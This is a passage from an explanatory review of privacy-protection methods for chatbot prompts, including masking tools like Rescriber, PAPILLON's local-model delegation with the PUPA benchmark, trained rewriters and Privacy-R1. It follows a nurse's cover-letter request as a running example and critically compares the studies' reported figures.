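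The students' understanding changed less than their behaviour. They answered the same open questions at least a week before the first session and at least a week after the second. Beforehand, all ten suggested leaving sensitive information out, but only three mentioned masking individual details. Afterwards, all ten mentioned masking. Their ideas about what counts as sensitive, and why it matters, hardly changed. Only two students opened the panel's questions and answers, and only one read any. The students apparently learned from using the panel and had little interest in its explanations.

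The study had no comparison group that did both sessions without the panel. In the final survey, seven students said the study had made them think more about privacy or be more careful, but the researchers didn't watch them use a chatbot again.

Three students at first thought that the panel had already masked the details it listed. A user who believed this and pressed send would disclose those details while thinking they were hidden. The option to use fake names also gave everyone in a message the same name, so some students avoided it when the chatbot had to tell people apart. Rescriber avoids this problem by using numbered placeholders.

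### Clues that neither tool looks for

Both tools look for words that state something personal, but a language model can also infer facts that a text only implies. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can anticipate and prevent such inferences. The study showed 240 US adults short, artificially generated comments styled as social media posts. Each comment implied one of eight traits: age, sex, birthplace, location, education, income, occupation or relationship status. In one, the writer mentions that turning 30 made people respect "me driving them around more", which implies that the writer drives a taxi.

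Each participant judged four comments, rating how likely it was that a model could infer each trait. They identified the implied trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%), and people who often used chatbots did no better than others.

The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it without changing the meaning. They gave ChatGPT the same task and ran the comments through Rescriber. Finally, they had a language model try to infer the trait from each new version.

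| Who or what changed the comment | Attempts that hid the trait |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, with abstraction | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change. If the rest count as failures, its rates fall to about 19% and 9%. The comparison puts Rescriber at a disadvantage, because it wasn't designed for this purpose, and participants and ChatGPT were told which trait to hide. Using ChatGPT also requires sending it the original comment.

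The most common method, paraphrasing, often left the clue in place. One comment implied a master's degree with the words "MBA felt right". A participant hid this by changing "MBA" to "my degree", but another cut a reference to careers and left "MBA" in. The researchers picked a sample of 124 rewrites with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so its success rates are useful only for comparing the methods. Paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, deletion 63%, generalising 67% and making the statement ambiguous 71%, though the figure for ambiguity rests on just 14 rewrites.

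Participants were working on strangers' invented comments, and 28% weren't at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw. They might try harder with their own text. But they also had advantages users normally lack, because they knew a trait was at risk and, by the time they rewrote the comment, which trait it was.

### Maria's choices

Rescriber's categories cover nine details in Maria's request: both names, the phone number, her age, the cancer, March, the nine years, the hospital and Leeds. The letter needs only the last three. Placeholders would work for the hospital and the city, because write-back would restore them. A placeholder for "nine years" would work less well, because ChatGPT would have no basis for presenting her as a veteran rather than a beginner. No category covers family ties, so Rescriber might well miss "brother-in-law".

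Write-back could reveal Maria's illness to the hospital's recruiter. If she replaced "cancer" with a placeholder, ChatGPT might use the placeholder in the letter to say she had completed treatment, and Rescriber would then restore the word. Deleting the sentence about her illness from the prompt would be safer, but Rescriber offers only replacement and abstraction, so she would have to think of this herself.

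In the invented figures used earlier, about ten nurses in Leeds share Maria's age and her nine years in intensive care. Changing "41" to "in my forties" raises that to perhaps 100, and leaving her age out raises it to 400. The highlight doesn't show her these numbers. She can safely drop her age from a cover letter, but the choice is harder if she also asks whether it's too late to retrain as a midwife, because the answer depends on her age. "In my forties" might then be a reasonable compromise.

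Tom's details are harder to judge because Maria decides whether to expose his information. She could phone him to ask, but few people would do that in the middle of writing a prompt. She would lose almost nothing by replacing his phone number, because write-back would restore it in the letter. Software could therefore mask other people's names and numbers by default and reveal them only if the user chooses to. Masking both names would also help if she asked whether a relative is a suitable referee, because the family tie alone reveals little about Tom.

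### How much to leave to the user

Users know what a detector can't determine, such as whether a name belongs to a colleague or a character in a story, and which details matter for the answer they want. One of Rescriber's users accepted "a city in NY" as a replacement for "Yonkers" because it was precise enough for recommendations in the area. Another rejected "State Park" as a replacement for "downtown Troy" because it changed the meaning. Control also affects how people feel. *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for AI agents that browse the web, found that privacy notices made people anxious if they couldn't act on them.

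Users are less good at judging how much personal detail a model needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, took real prompts containing personal details and searched for the most heavily masked version that still gave an acceptable answer. With GPT-5 answering, they could replace 85.7% of the details with placeholders and generalise another 8.6%. The students who kept details for fear of a slightly worse answer probably worried too much. Software doesn't easily solve this, though, because models asked to pick the necessary details directly, without a search, tended to reveal too much.

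Repeated warnings also lose their effect. According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most studies that measured behaviour found that people dismiss security and privacy notices more often than they should. Some researchers attribute this to *habituation*, in which people respond less to a notice the more often they see it. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) describes *privacy fatigue*, in which repeated decisions leave people exhausted and less willing to manage their privacy.

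Judging by the WildChat study, a tool that flagged every name and organisation would interrupt most messages, so its warnings could quickly become tiresome. Two of the ten students found the panel's interruptions tedious within a single session. Neither the student study nor the Rescriber interviews followed people for weeks or months, so they don't show whether users would keep reading the warnings.

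Even a user who reads every warning may trust the tool too much. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that masking tools give people only an illusion of control and can be worse than nothing if they make people share more. They do think masking suits someone who wants help with casual emails. *A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (2026) also warns that users may assume that whatever a tool doesn't flag is safe. The students' behaviour gives this worry some support, because only one looked for details the panel had missed, although the panel carried a note that its list might be incomplete.

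Asking fewer and better questions would reduce both fatigue and effort. Each student had at least one type of detail that they always masked the same way, and two wanted the panel to remember their preferences. A tool could mask such details automatically and ask only about those that might change the answer. For the cover letter, it could mask both names and the phone number without asking, then ask Maria whether she wants to mention her illness at all.

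## PAPILLON: a local model writes the prompt for the hosted one

Rescriber leaves the user to decide what to do about each private detail. A local model could instead do the whole job by writing a new prompt for the hosted model and then adapting the answer. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) named this task privacy-conscious delegation in *PAPILLON*. They built a system that attempts it, also called PAPILLON, and a benchmark for comparing systems. They published the paper at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025, and several later projects have used its definitions and test prompts.

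### The task and the three steps

A system for privacy-conscious delegation must produce the best answer it can while revealing as few private units as possible to the hosted model. The researchers judge its answer against a *target*, such as a hosted model's reply to the unedited request.

This definition lets a system answer easy requests with the local model alone. PAPILLON doesn't do this. It consults the hosted model every time, and the researchers describe it as addressing a simpler version of the task. It works in three steps:

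1. The local model reads the user's request, writes out some brief reasoning and composes a new prompt. Its instructions tell it to protect the user's privacy and not to answer the request itself.
2. The hosted model receives only the new prompt and answers it.
3. The local model reads the original request together with the hosted model's answer, and writes the final answer for the user.

For Maria, the local model might write: "Write a cover letter for an experienced intensive care nurse applying for a ward post. Leave spaces for the names, the hospital and the referee's details." The hosted model would draft a general letter. The local model would then add Maria Keller's name, St Anne's Hospital, her nine years of experience and Tom Reed's phone number.

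Unlike Rescriber's write-back, PAPILLON's last step generates new text, so the local model can restore details that had no placeholder and adjust the sentences around them, but it can also make mistakes. At this step the local model receives Maria's whole request, including the cancer treatment, and has no instruction to keep anything out of the finished letter. PAPILLON limits the information the hosted model receives, but Maria would still have to check what the letter reveals to the recruiter.

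### A benchmark of 901 real prompts

To test PAPILLON, the researchers built PUPA (Private User Prompt Annotations), a dataset of 901 real requests from WildChat in which people had disclosed private details. Each entry contains the user's prompt, a list of the private units in it and ChatGPT's original answer, which serves as the target.

The researchers started with the chats that Mireshghallah and colleagues had labelled by topic. They kept three topics in which people tend to state personal details outright: job, visa and other applications; financial and corporate matters; and quoted emails and messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small hosted model from OpenAI, then searched the rest of WildChat for more chats on these topics. The researchers split the conversations into single messages and discarded those that depended on earlier messages or contained no PII. This left 237 prompts from the previously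 labelled chats, which they used for testing, and 664 from the new chats, from which they drew prompts for tuning the system.

The average test prompt is about 1,450 characters long, six times the length of Maria's request, and contains three private units. Financial and corporate matters make up 47% of the test prompts and 29% of the tuning prompts, while applications make up 16% of the test prompts and 41% of the tuning prompts. Because the mixes differ, a good test score can't come just from tuning on the same mix of requests.

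The lists of private units are less dependable. To produce them, GPT-4o-mini replaced the PII in each prompt with a marker, and software compared the two versions to recover the missing words. The model's instructions mentioned names, companies, places where people come from or live, addresses and social media links, with no exception for companies unrelated to the user. One entry, printed in the *Tutorial* for DSPy, software for building language-model systems, is a Russian request for information about Coca-Cola's "Share a Coke" campaign, and its only private unit is "coca-cola". The researchers acknowledge that language models tend to redact too much, and they hadn't yet checked the lists by hand.

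### How the benchmark scores leakage and quality

Leakage is the share of the private units that reach the hosted model:

> leakage = private units in the new prompt ÷ private units in the original request

A model judge checks the new prompt for each unit separately and is told to ignore celebrity names. If the local model described Maria as "returning to work after cancer treatment" and left out everything else, one of the six private units in her request would remain, so the leakage would be 1 ÷ 6, or 16.7%.

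PUPA's method would produce a different list for her, probably both names, the phone number, the hospital and Leeds. The prompt about her cancer treatment would score 0% leakage, because her illness isn't on the list. A prompt that named the hospital and the city, both of which the letter needs, would score 40%. PUPA's leakage figures therefore mainly measure how well a system hides names and places, rather than illnesses or family ties.

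To assess quality, the judge compares the system's answer with the target and decides whether the system's answer is at least as good. Model judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers repeat the comparison with the order reversed. The system fails only if the judge prefers the target both times. If the two verdicts conflict, the answers count as equally good and the system passes.

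This rule is lenient enough that a judge answering at random would fail a system only one time in four, giving it a score of 75. A score in the seventies is therefore less impressive than it looks. The judge is clearly not guessing, though, since real scores fall as low as 41.

The researchers checked both measures against people's opinions. For quality, they took 50 pairs of answers, one from a local model and one from ChatGPT, and had five or seven paid participants choose the better answer in each pair or call it a tie. When the judge had failed the local model's answer, the participants agreed in 70.8% of cases (17 of 24). When the judge had passed it, they agreed in 65.4% (17 of 26) and preferred ChatGPT's answer in the other nine.

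The leakage judge did better, agreeing with the majority of five participants on 86% of the same 50 rewritten prompts. In most of the disagreements, the judge reported a leak that the participants didn't see, so the true leakage may be slightly lower than the scores. However, the participants looked only for units on PUPA's lists, so they couldn't correct for anything the lists left out.

### Tuning the instructions

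The researchers didn't retrain any of the models. They improved the instructions for the two local steps with MIPRO v2, software that proposes alternative wordings, tries them on batches of examples and keeps the ones that score best. It had 150 prompts to learn from, another 150 to check its choices, and 200 attempts for each local model. It tried to maximise this score:

> (quality − leakage + well-formedness) ÷ 2

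Well-formedness is 1 if the local model's output is a usable prompt and 0 if it isn't, for example because it opens with a remark to the user. A system scores 1 if the prompt is usable and leaks nothing and the answer passes. The score drops to 0.5 if only the answer fails, or if the answer passes but the prompt leaks every private unit. The formula therefore penalizes a poor answer as much as a complete loss of privacy, though many users would not consider them equally bad. It also gives every private unit the same weight, so leaking a famous brand counts as much as leaking a phone number.

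For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that can run on a good laptop, the tuned instructions for the first step focus on abstracting specific details while keeping the essence of the request. The instructions for the last step are to write with creativity and emotional resonance and to "surprise the user with insightful perspectives". This may produce essays that a judge prefers, but it's a poor way to reword a short email.

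### What the pipeline scored

The following table shows quality and leakage on the 237 test prompts for six local models, before and after tuning. GPT-4o-mini was the hosted model throughout.

| Local model | Quality before | Quality after | Leakage before | Leakage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.2 | 58.0 | 27.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.3 | 60.9 | 23.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8 | 79.3 | 30.9% | 21.2% |
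| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 85.5 | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 77.6 | 36.9% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small (22B) | 85.3 | 85.3 | 30.3% | 27.4% |

After tuning, the pipeline with Llama 3.1 8B had the highest quality and the lowest leakage. Its leakage of 7.5% means that roughly one unit leaked for every four or five prompts, since each prompt contained about three units. The two smallest models improved in quality but leaked more. Tuning sharply reduced the leakage of Mistral 7B and barely changed Mistral Small, the largest of the six models.

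The researchers examined the prompts Mistral Small wrote to find out why. The model was careful with people's names but less so with nationalities and companies. It was also less protective of details that weren't about the user, such as those in a text for translation. A system like that might hide Maria's name but send Tom's details.

Low leakage seems to depend on tuning for it. In 2026 Li, Yu and Hirschberg tuned the same pipeline with an objective that replaced leakage with an estimate of k-anonymity. Leakage rose from 24.9% to 35.8% with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.1% to 66.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B, another open model. Their starting figure for Llama was higher than the 17.4% in the original study. They used a newer judge, which may account for much of that difference, so leakage scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

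Delegation cost slightly more than using the hosted model directly. OpenAI's charges for all 237 test prompts were $0.063 for the original requests and $0.076 with PAPILLON. PAPILLON's prompts were on average 194 *tokens* (words or parts of words) shorter, but the answers were 136 tokens longer, and providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. These charges exclude the cost of running the local model twice for each request. They are too small to matter to an individual user, who would be more likely to notice the wait while three steps run one after another.

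### The local model on its own

A separate table in the paper gives a score for Llama 3.1 8B answering the full requests by itself. This setup sends nothing to anyone, so its leakage is zero. The table below compares it with the alternatives.

| System | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full prompt | 88.2 | 100% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 85.5 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5 | 0% |
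| GPT-4o-mini with the redacted prompt | 77.2 | 0% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 71.8 | 17.4% |

Delegation gained four points over the local model, or about nine of the 237 prompts. The system sent some version of all 237 requests to OpenAI to achieve this gain. The paper notes that the pipeline outperformed its local model but doesn't discuss how narrow the margin was.

The local model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave better answers on its own than GPT-4o-mini did with a redacted prompt. But the redaction was crude. It replaced every redacted detail with the same marker, so the hosted model couldn't tell two people apart, and the paper describes no step that put the originals back into the answer. It would also have removed "Coca-Cola" from a question about Coca-Cola. Redaction might have scored higher with numbered placeholders and a step to restore the originals, as in Rescriber.

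The four-point gain could also be partly or wholly due to chance. With 237 prompts, each score has a margin of error of nearly five points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both systems answered the same prompts, but the paper doesn't report how often one passed where the other failed.

The judge's errors shrink the gain further. In the human check, participants accepted about 65% of the answers that the judge had passed and 29% of those that it had failed. If those rates hold here, moving four answers in a hundred from fail to pass adds only about 1.4 answers that people would accept. The pipeline also used tuned instructions, and the paper doesn't describe any tuning for the local model on its own.

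Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, trained a system to decide which sentences of a request to send, and tested it on PUPA. They list a score of 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B alone, but PAPILLON reports that score for its untuned pipeline. Three of their other four scores for local models alone also match PAPILLON's untuned pipeline, so they seem to have copied the wrong column. Measured against 71.8, PAPILLON's gain over the local model alone appears larger, at almost 14 points.

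Some of the evidence favours delegation. The local model scored only 6.7 points below GPT-4o-mini, and PAPILLON closed about 60% of that gap. With GPT-4 Turbo as the hosted model, the pipeline scored 87.4, almost six points above the local model.

But replacing the hosted model changed the pipeline's score very little. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 64.3 on the full prompts, far below Llama 3.1 8B, yet the pipeline that used it scored 83.8. Across four hosted models, the pipeline's score varied by less than four points, while the models' own scores varied by almost 27. The local model apparently determined most of the quality of the final answers.

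These results come from requests to write or polish ordinary business and application text, which an 8-billion-parameter model does reasonably well, so they don't show that people can do without hosted models. The hosted model's advantage could be much larger on a difficult legal or mathematical question.

The results suggest that a system should first decide whether to delegate at all. Llama 3.1 8B gave a passing answer to about 193 of the 237 prompts, so a system that chose perfectly would have consulted the hosted model for only the other 44. No system can choose perfectly, because the local model would have to recognise its own bad answers. But even a rough choice would keep many requests, including their subject matter, entirely on the user's device. The leakage score does not measure exposure of subject matter.

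### How the rewriting goes wrong

The PAPILLON paper includes five complete examples, with invented names in place of the real ones. In one of the failures, a user wanted a message to a colleague reworded. The message proposed fetching a monitor and a laptop by Uber, because sending them by courier would mean buying boxes and wrapping. The local model turned this into a general question about cost-effective ways to ship sensitive electronics, and GPT-4o-mini replied with a long guide to carriers, packaging and insurance. The local model then wrote a message recommending a specialised carrier such as FedEx or UPS, the opposite of what the user had proposed.

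The other failure involves the WildChat message in which a business contact agrees to 1.75 instead of 2.00. The local model asked GPT-4o-mini for a scenario in which a negotiation ends in a compromise on price, and GPT-4o-mini invented two companies and a half-million-dollar deal. The final reply to the message discussed those companies as if the sender had mentioned them.

Both examples have a leakage score of zero, but the local model removed most of the task along with all the private units. To reword a text, the hosted model needs the text itself, not a general prompt about the same subject. Replacing just the names would have worked better, because the hosted model could have reworded the message about the Uber without being given the sender's name.

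The last step didn't catch either mistake, although the local model was given the original request. Its instructions tell it to complete the request by referring to the hosted model's answer, which they say comes from a better model. They don't mention that the answer might be irrelevant.

PAPILLON does better when the user wants something new. One man wanted a sales call script that included his name and that of his courier firm. ChatGPT had misread his request and written a script in which the caller asks to speak to him. PAPILLON's prompt left out both names and requested a script in which the caller introduces himself and his company, and the local model then put the man's name in the right place. In an example close to Maria's case, an applicant wanted a formal email about a job at the technology company Wipro. The local model requested a general template, then added the company's name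 and location. The judge passed the resulting email, even though it still contained the placeholder "[number of days/weeks]" and praised Wipro's commitment to innovation, which the applicant hadn't mentioned.

Huang and colleagues measured some of these problems on a larger scale and found that 9.2% of PAPILLON's new prompts contained sensitive details that weren't in the original request. An invented detail doesn't expose a real secret, but it can mislead the hosted model, and an operator that stores the prompt may record something false about the user.

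They also compared PAPILLON with the local model alone on new test prompts, using PAPILLON's published instructions and GPT-4o as the hosted model. For the general requests, most of which were artificial, they used PAPILLON's method of judging quality. The medical prompts were exam questions, scored by the percentage answered correctly.

| Local model | General, alone | General, PAPILLON | Medical, alone | Medical, PAPILLON |
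|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.9 | 93.5 | 47.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 92.2 | 60.7 | 49.2 |

On general requests, delegation helped all three local models. On medical questions, it helped Qwen 2.5 7B a great deal and hurt Llama 3.1 8B by about as much, probably because Qwen passed on more of the necessary facts to GPT-4o. Qwen kept 81% of the details needed for the medical answers, while Llama kept 62%. A model that is good at hiding names may also remove a symptom needed for the right diagnosis.

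In this test, after Presidio had masked the PII, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the local Llama 3.1 8B did alone on both general requests (89.2) and medical ones (64.2). But Presidio removes much less than the redaction in the PAPILLON study. It left in more than half of the unnecessary private details in the general requests.

### What the design leaves out

PAPILLON handles one message at a time. PUPA excludes every prompt that depended on an earlier message, so the results don't cover follow-ups such as "make it shorter" or "mention that I can start in May". In a longer conversation, the system would have to keep track of what it had already revealed.

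The benchmark also covers only PII that users state outright, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out illnesses and sexual preferences. Trained rewriters, such as the one Huang and colleagues built, partly address this by learning which details a task needs.

PAPILLON offers no formal guarantee either. An average leakage of 7.5% doesn't limit how much of any one prompt can leak, and the system may occasionally send everything. The paper names *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any one person's data, as a possible direction for later work.

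### Newer models

The models in the PAPILLON study date from 2024 or earlier. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tuned the same pipeline with newer ones. Its software has a language model read records of the pipeline's attempts, work out what went wrong and propose better instructions. The paper's single score for PUPA rose from 80.8 to 91.9 with Qwen3 8B and from 78.6 to as much as 96.5 with GPT-4.1 mini. The older tuner, MIPRO v2, reached 81.6 and 83.4 with the same two models.

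DSPy's guide to the same method calculates this single score as the average of quality and the share of private units that didn't leak. That formula gives 89.0 for the tuned PAPILLON pipeline and 90.8 for Llama 3.1 8B alone on the original results. A high score therefore doesn't show that delegation was worthwhile without the local model's own score for comparison, which the main results in *GEPA* don't include.

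GPT-4.1 mini is also a hosted model, so it only stood in for a local one in these experiments. For simplicity, DSPy's guide also uses a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, in the local role. Anyone who copied that code without replacing the model would send OpenAI the full request before the system removed anything from it.

Local models have also improved since 2024. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that the best single local model it tested, GPT-OSS-120B, could handle almost three-quarters of one-off chat and reasoning questions. That model is about 15 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B and needs a far more powerful machine than most people own. Local models did best on creative and humanities subjects and worst on technical fields such as architecture and engineering. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of personal assistants that run on people's own devices, found that local set-ups matched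 hosted models on four of eight benchmarks and were 3.2 percentage points less accurate overall.

A local model can probably write Maria's cover letter well enough by itself, in which case she would have no reason to send a prompt to a hosted one. Delegation helps more with questions that require specialist knowledge, such as how her treatment affects her rights at work.

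## Sending only what the task needs

PAPILLON's leakage score counts a name as private whether or not the request depends on it. In *Need to Know*, Huang and colleagues instead trained a local model to send a detail only if the task needs it, as in their peanut allergy example.

The rule comes from the theory of contextual integrity, which researchers first applied to assistants that pass information to other people. *AirGapAgent* (2024) gives the example of an assistant booking a restaurant table, which may mention the user's allergies but not the rest of their medical history. In *Protecting Users From Themselves* (2025), Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues studied what users send to the assistant itself. Their method, which Huang and colleagues call PUFT, uses a local model to identify the task, sort the sensitive details by whether the task needs them, and rewrite the prompt. PUFT relies entirely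 on written instructions, whereas Huang and colleagues trained a model to do the rewriting.

### Two lists and two kinds of error

Huang and colleagues list two kinds of *spans* (stretches of text such as "nine years in intensive care") for each request. The hosted model needs the *essential* spans for the task, while the *non-essential* spans are sensitive but irrelevant to it. A rewriter commits *over-disclosure* when it sends a non-essential span and *over-removal* when it drops an essential one. A leakage score can't detect over-removal, because even an empty prompt would show no leakage.

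Maria's cover letter needs to mention the ward nurse post, the hospital and her nine years' experience in intensive care, but it doesn't need her six private units. Masking every organisation would hide the hospital, which the letter needs, and masking only PII would still disclose the word "cancer".

### A benchmark with the labels fixed first

Training and testing a rewriter on this rule requires requests with both lists attached, and real conversations provide too few of them. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Ngong's team, which found unnecessary sensitive details in 2,849 of 11,305 ShareGPT conversations. Huang's team also wanted the same detail to appear in requests that need it and requests that don't, so they used software to generate most of their benchmark, DelegateCI-Bench.

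A program first chooses one of 11 subject areas and one of 20 task types. It then draws sensitive details from 30 kinds, such as medication or salary, and sets whose they are and which are essential. In 15% of cases it also adds a trap, such as two people's health conditions in a request that needs only one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes a natural message containing all the details. GPT-4o reads the message without seeing the plan and sorts the details into essential and non-essential. Huang and colleagues keep the message if GPT-4o correctly places at least about 80% of the details on each list, and roughly 85% of messages pass.

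The benchmark has 3,167 samples, including 2,217 general requests, 345 of which come from WildChat. To find those 345, Huang and colleagues filtered 352,000 conversations down to about 50,000 single English messages. GPT-4o-mini picked out 656 that exposed unnecessary private information, and 345 remained after GPT-4o labelled them.

The other 950 samples are medical exam questions whose answers depend on sensitive facts. GPT-4o extracted the facts that determine the diagnosis as essential spans, then added invented personal details with no medical relevance. A rewriter that treats all health information as private would remove the symptoms and make these questions unanswerable.

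### How the training reward works

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, by trial and error. For each request the model writes eight prompts, a program scores them, and training makes the prompts that score above the group's average more likely. The program calculates the score, or *reward*, in three steps:

1. It looks for each non-essential span in the new prompt. A span counts as leaked if all its significant words appear there, or if a separate measure finds the prompt close enough to it in meaning. A single leak sets the reward to −1, and so does an empty prompt.
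2. If nothing leaked, it works out the share of essential spans that the prompt kept and raises this share to a power between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the result by a length factor. The factor is 1 if the prompt is no longer than a target version that a stronger model wrote, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

> reward = (share of essentials kept)^α × min(1, e^(1 − length ÷ target length))

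The length factor stops the model from padding a prompt to try to cover more essentials. The paper does not give a value for the power, α, so the following example uses 0.5 (a square root).

Suppose the rewriter turns Maria's request into "Write a cover letter for a ward nurse post, for a nurse with nine years in intensive care. Leave gaps for the names." This keeps two of the three essentials but omits the hospital. If the prompt is within the target length, the reward is the square root of 2/3, or 0.82. If it is 20% too long, the reward is multiplied by a length factor, also 0.82, and falls to 0.67. If the prompt adds "who has finished cancer treatment", the reward is −1.

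The power makes the first successes count most. With α at 0.5 and three essentials, the first one the rewriter keeps is worth 0.58, the second 0.24 and the third 0.18, whereas scoring by the simple share kept would make each worth 0.33. This gives a clearer signal to a model that is only starting to learn.

Under the fixed penalty, a prompt that leaks nothing and keeps no essentials scores 0, which is higher than the score of a prompt that keeps every essential but leaks one detail. Leaking one detail also lowers the score as much as leaking all six, so once a prompt contains a leak, hiding the other details doesn't raise its score.

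Both main parts of the reward are necessary. When Huang and colleagues retrained the model without the leak penalty, the share of general prompts with a leak rose from 8.0% to 49.7%. Without the credit for essentials, the model kept only 29.9% of the essential medical spans, down from 71.0%.

### What the trained rewriter gained

The trained rewriter performs PAPILLON's first step, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same, with GPT-4o as the hosted model. The table adds PUFT and the trained rewriter to the earlier comparison of PAPILLON with local models alone, on the same 1,600 test samples. As before, general scores use PAPILLON's lenient comparison, and medical scores are the percentage of correct answers.

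| Requests and local model | Local model alone | PAPILLON | PUFT | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 89.5 |
| General, Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| General, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 34.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 41.2 |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.3 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 62.0 |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 49.2 | 62.8 | 66.7 |

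Averaged over general and medical requests, the gain over the local model was 12.5 points with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 10.1 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 6.6 with Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's main text reports the largest gain as 12.5 points, but its abstract gives it as 10.1.

With Presidio masking the PII, GPT-4o averaged 76.7. Huang and colleagues' rewriter scored higher with the two larger local models, at 78.7 and 80.5, but lower with the smallest, at 65.4. Their statement that the rewriter had the best average of all the protected methods with every local model is therefore true only if Presidio is excluded.

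Presidio probably did well because GPT-4o's answer went straight to the user. In the other methods, the local model writes the final answer, and a weak one can write a poor answer even from good advice. All three local models used the same trained rewriter, so GPT-4o received the same kind of prompt each time, yet medical accuracy ranged from 41.2% to 66.7% depending on which local model wrote the final answer.

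Delegation therefore helps most when the local model can't answer well alone but can use a good answer. On general requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gained 17.7 points, while Qwen 2.5 7B gained only 5.4 because it already scored 89.9 alone. On medical questions, the 7B model gained 14.7 points, while the 1.5B model gained only 7.2, even though GPT-4o can answer 79.5% of the full questions correctly.

The rewriter leaked at least one non-essential span in 8.0% of general prompts and 4.2% of medical ones. Presidio leaked in 89.6% of the general prompts but only 1.8% of the medical ones, where it also kept more of the essentials than the rewriter did (95.3%, compared with 71.0%). Presidio removes details by type, and the medical set was meant to show the harm of doing so. It may have done better there because the invented details in that set were mostly of kinds it recognises.

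A broader check gave much worse results. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts for any disclosure, including ones that emerge only from several clues together. It found at least one in 68.4% of the trained rewriter's prompts, 76.4% of PAPILLON's and 86.2% of Presidio's. In Huang and colleagues' figures, PAPILLON had a lower combined rate of leaks (15.8% direct and 4.2% paraphrased) than their rewriter (23.0% and 2.2%), although they write that the rewriter's was the lowest. Some of the rewriter's direct leaks may be essential details that it was right to send.

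The rewriter also invented sensitive details in 6.6% of its prompts. In one, it added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who suddenly turned pale.

### Learning which sentences to send

Hui and colleagues' system, Privacy-R1 (PrivacyPAD in an earlier version), learns what a task needs from whether the final answer is good enough, without labels marking which details are essential. It splits a request into sentences, and a small network routes each one to the local or the hosted model. The local model then combines the two sets of results.

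The network starts by imitating a cautious rule that keeps every sentence containing PII on the device. Trial and error then teaches it when to break the rule, using this reward:

> reward = answer quality − 5 × leakage²

As in PAPILLON, answer quality is 1 if a model judge passes the final answer and 0 otherwise. Squaring the leakage penalizes small leaks lightly and large ones heavily.

Maria's second sentence, "I am Maria Keller, 41, with nine years in intensive care," contains one fact that the letter needs and two of her six private units. If the system sends it, leakage is one third and the penalty is 5 × 1/9, or 0.56. That is less than the 1 point for a good answer, so the system would send her name and age if the answer depended on the sentence. Adding the sentence about her cancer treatment raises leakage to a half and the penalty to 1.25, which is more than the system can gain from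 any answer. The system chooses between whole sentences, so it can't send her nine years of experience without her name.

To test the system on harder material, Hui and colleagues had GPT-5 insert invented names, clinics, dates and record numbers into 1,020 anonymised conversations between patients and doctors. They compared four approaches on 204 of these conversations, using Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the hosted one.

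| Approach | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 55.0 | 0% |
| Cautious rule only | 70.5 | 2.5% |
| PAPILLON | 82.0 | 9.2% |
| Privacy-R1 | 89.5 | 5.1% |

With the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B as the local model, Privacy-R1 scored 75.3, compared with 25.5 for the local model alone, but it leaked 18.2% of the private units. On PUPA, whose requests are mostly business and application text, Privacy-R1 led PAPILLON by only 0.6 points with Llama 3.1 8B, or one or two prompts out of 237.

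The number 5 in the reward sets how cautious the system is. In tests with Qwen2 7B, changing it to 1 gave a quality score of 90.1 and leakage of 15.5%, while changing it to 20 gave a quality score of 79.2 and leakage of 1.2%. An app maker could offer this as a setting, though few users would understand the tradeoff between quality and privacy.

Hui and colleagues credit the squared penalty with preventing severe leaks. A version with an unsquared penalty leaked more than 80% of the private details in 16.2% of test cases, versus 1.1% with the squared one. This is puzzling because leakage never exceeds 1, and squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. At the same weight, the unsquared penalty would be harsher for every partial leak and equal for a total one. The paper doesn't give the weight for the unsquared version, and a lower one would explain the result.

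### Preferences in the user's own words

Users may want to hide details the task needs, or be willing to share details it doesn't need. *Controlling What You Share* (Ramírez, Birch and Titov, 2025) lets users state such preferences in a *privacy profile*, a few sentences about what the local model may and may not pass on. Maria could write: "You can mention my illness, but keep my name and anything about Tom to yourself."

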